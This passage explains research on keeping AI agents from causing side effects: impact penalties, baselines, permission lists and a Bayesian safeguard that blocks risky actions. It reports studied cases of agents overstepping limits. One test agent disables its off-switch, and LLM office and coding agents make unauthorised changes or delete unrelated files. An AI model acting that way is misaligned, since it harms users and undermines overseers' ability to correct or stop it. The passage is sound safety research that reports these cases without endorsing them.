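where $d$ measures how far the world is from some baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent could still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward would outweigh the penalty.

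Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring $d$ by the options that the agent destroys:

1. For every possible state of the world, score how easily the agent could bring it about from the current state. The score is 1 if the world is already in that state, lower if getting there takes more steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there.
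2. Score every state again, starting from the baseline.
3. Average the drops in the scores, counting any increase as zero.

In symbols, if $R(x; s)$ is the score for reaching state $s$ from state $x$, and there are $N$ states, the penalty for being in state $x$ when the baseline is $x'$ is

$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_s \max\big(R(x'; s) - R(x; s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a small world has ten states, five with the vase intact and five with it broken. If we ignore how long each state takes to reach, breaking the vase gives $d = 0.5$ because it puts five of the ten states permanently out of reach. Moving a chair gives $d = 0$ if the agent can move it back.

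A simpler measure than relative reachability would penalise the agent only for making it impossible to return to the baseline. But after breaking one vase, the agent would already have received the maximum penalty and would have no reason to spare the others. When Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a simple grid world, the agent with the simpler measure pushed a box into a corner, where the box got stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that kept the box movable.

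Relative reachability still works poorly when there are many vases. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one makes half of all possible arrangements unreachable, and breaking two makes three-quarters unreachable. After ten, the penalty is already 0.999, so breaking the other 90 adds almost nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, since people care about some much more than others, but someone would have to provide the weights.

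*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals instead of states. In its method, *attainable utility preservation*, the designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal after acting and after doing nothing. It then adds up the differences and divides by the total it could achieve after doing nothing.

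Suppose an agent could score 8, 5 and 7 on three extra goals after doing nothing, and 8, 2 and 9 after a certain action. The differences are 0, 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and the total after doing nothing is 20. If the task reward is 1 and the penalty has a strength of 0.67, the agent receives

$$1 - 0.67 \times \frac{5}{20} \approx 0.83.$$

The idea is that a seriously harmful act, such as wrecking expensive equipment, interferes with many different goals, probably including the ones the designer forgot to mention. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, just five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

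The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. The simplest version of the agent still disabled its off-switch, because it compared the situations only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. Looking further ahead can fix this, but the agent then needs a model to predict what will happen.

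### Compared with doing what?

These penalties all depend on the baseline, and every obvious choice can go wrong:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt to break |
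| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves the front door open on its way to the shops, and the wind knocks over a vase |

Krakovna and colleagues produced the sushi and conveyor-belt failures in grid worlds. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the open door. The door would stay open if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as no harm by comparison.

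The baseline is even harder to set when other agents are involved, because it requires predicting what they would do if the agent did nothing. If a delivery robot stops in a corridor, an employee might restart the robot, trip over it or carry the parcel herself. The baseline depends on which of these would happen, and that may change once she has learned how the robot behaves.

Several agents can also cause harm together without any one of them making a difference. Suppose a warehouse floor can bear one loaded robot but not two, and it collapses when three drive onto it. It would still have collapsed if any one of them had stayed away, so a penalty that compares each robot's action with doing nothing would penalise none of them. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with agents whose individual models leave out their joint effects. A separate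 supervising process monitors the agents and gives them a joint penalty for those effects, but the penalty must be specified in advance or learned from people.

If the world is chaotic enough that small disturbances soon change everything, it will look completely different from the baseline after any action. Lindner and colleagues point out that a strong penalty for departing from the baseline then stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one may let real harms through. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent that can trace every consequence of crossing a room will find far more to penalise. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, much like Hájek's repair for consequentialism. They knew of no method that had put this into practice.

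*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. It proves that, in a world without chance, this gives the agent no reason to interfere with events that would have happened anyway. But the proof assumes somebody has already chosen the baseline that defines what would have happened anyway, and the paper notes that the right choice isn't obvious in many settings.

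The size of a change is also a poor guide to how bad it is. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent this, the designer would again have to list which kinds of waste are harmful.

### Permission instead of prediction

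AI agents built on language models now handle people's email, calendars and files. Their designers can limit harm by specifying what the agents may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks, each with a list of permitted changes. The models made an unlisted change in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

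Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests. If a user asks an agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and Alice has sent two with the same subject, the agent should ask which one. The models had instructions to ask, but acted without asking in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous tasks. When the request was clear and the model completed the task, it still made an unauthorised change 4.1 percent of the time. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, calls it "harmful success" when an agent does what the user asked but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The user sees the finished task and may never look for the damage.

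A program can enforce a list of permitted changes without predicting their effects. But a permitted change can still do harm, as when an agent correctly forwards an email that its user should not have sent. The list also has to be short enough to protect people and long enough for the agent to be useful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports breaches of permission but doesn't measure how much damage the agents did, so some of the breaches may have been harmless or even welcome.

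### Blocking actions that might be harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard that estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm before it lets an AI agent act. The paper compares this safeguard to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence. If one member has the right theory but nobody knows which, the committee can be safe by listening to the member who predicts the highest chance of harm.

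Relying on the most pessimistic theory would be far too cautious if some theories were absurd, so the safeguard considers only those that fit the data well enough. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm given by any remaining theory as its estimate of the upper limit on the true chance.

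Suppose an AI system that manages a river wants to open a sluice gate, and there are three theories about how the bank downstream will behave:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the bank collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Solid bank | 70% | 1% |
| Soft bank | 25% | 4% |
| Hidden cavity | 5% | 20% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the safeguard drops the hidden-cavity theory, because 5 percent is less than a tenth of 100 percent. The upper limit on the risk is 4 percent, so the gate opens if the council accepts risks of up to 5 percent. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the safeguard keeps the theory, the limit rises to 20 percent, and the gate stays shut. Averaging the three theories would give 2.7 percent, which could hide a serious danger if the cavity is real.

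Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds this limit, provided that

$$\alpha < \delta \, p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system gave the true theory before it saw any data. If $p$ is 10 percent, setting $\alpha$ just below 0.001 makes the limit reliable with 99 percent probability. If $p$ is one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-8}$ for the same reliability, and the safeguard then has to take some very unlikely fears seriously.

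If the true theory isn't on the list, $p$ is zero and there is no guarantee, so the safeguard doesn't solve the problem of unawareness. The guarantee also assumes that the system can calculate the probabilities correctly and has a definition of harm that it can check as a yes-or-no event.

Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard on a game in which an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten levers with different payouts. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends. With a very small $\alpha$, the safeguard rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely triggered an explosion but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the safeguard did roughly as well as one that averaged the theories.

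Limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the total risk low. If every pull of a lever has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%.$$

An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need an extremely strict limit on each one. Bengio and colleagues also leave several problems open, such as how to search an enormous number of theories quickly and how to stop the agent from finding actions whose danger the safeguard underestimates.

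In 2025 Bengio and other researchers included this kind of safeguard in a broader proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio also founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that makes an agent more cautious after each failure and less cautious after each success. This can keep the agent's long-run failure rate close to a chosen target, but it only works for failures that people notice and survive.
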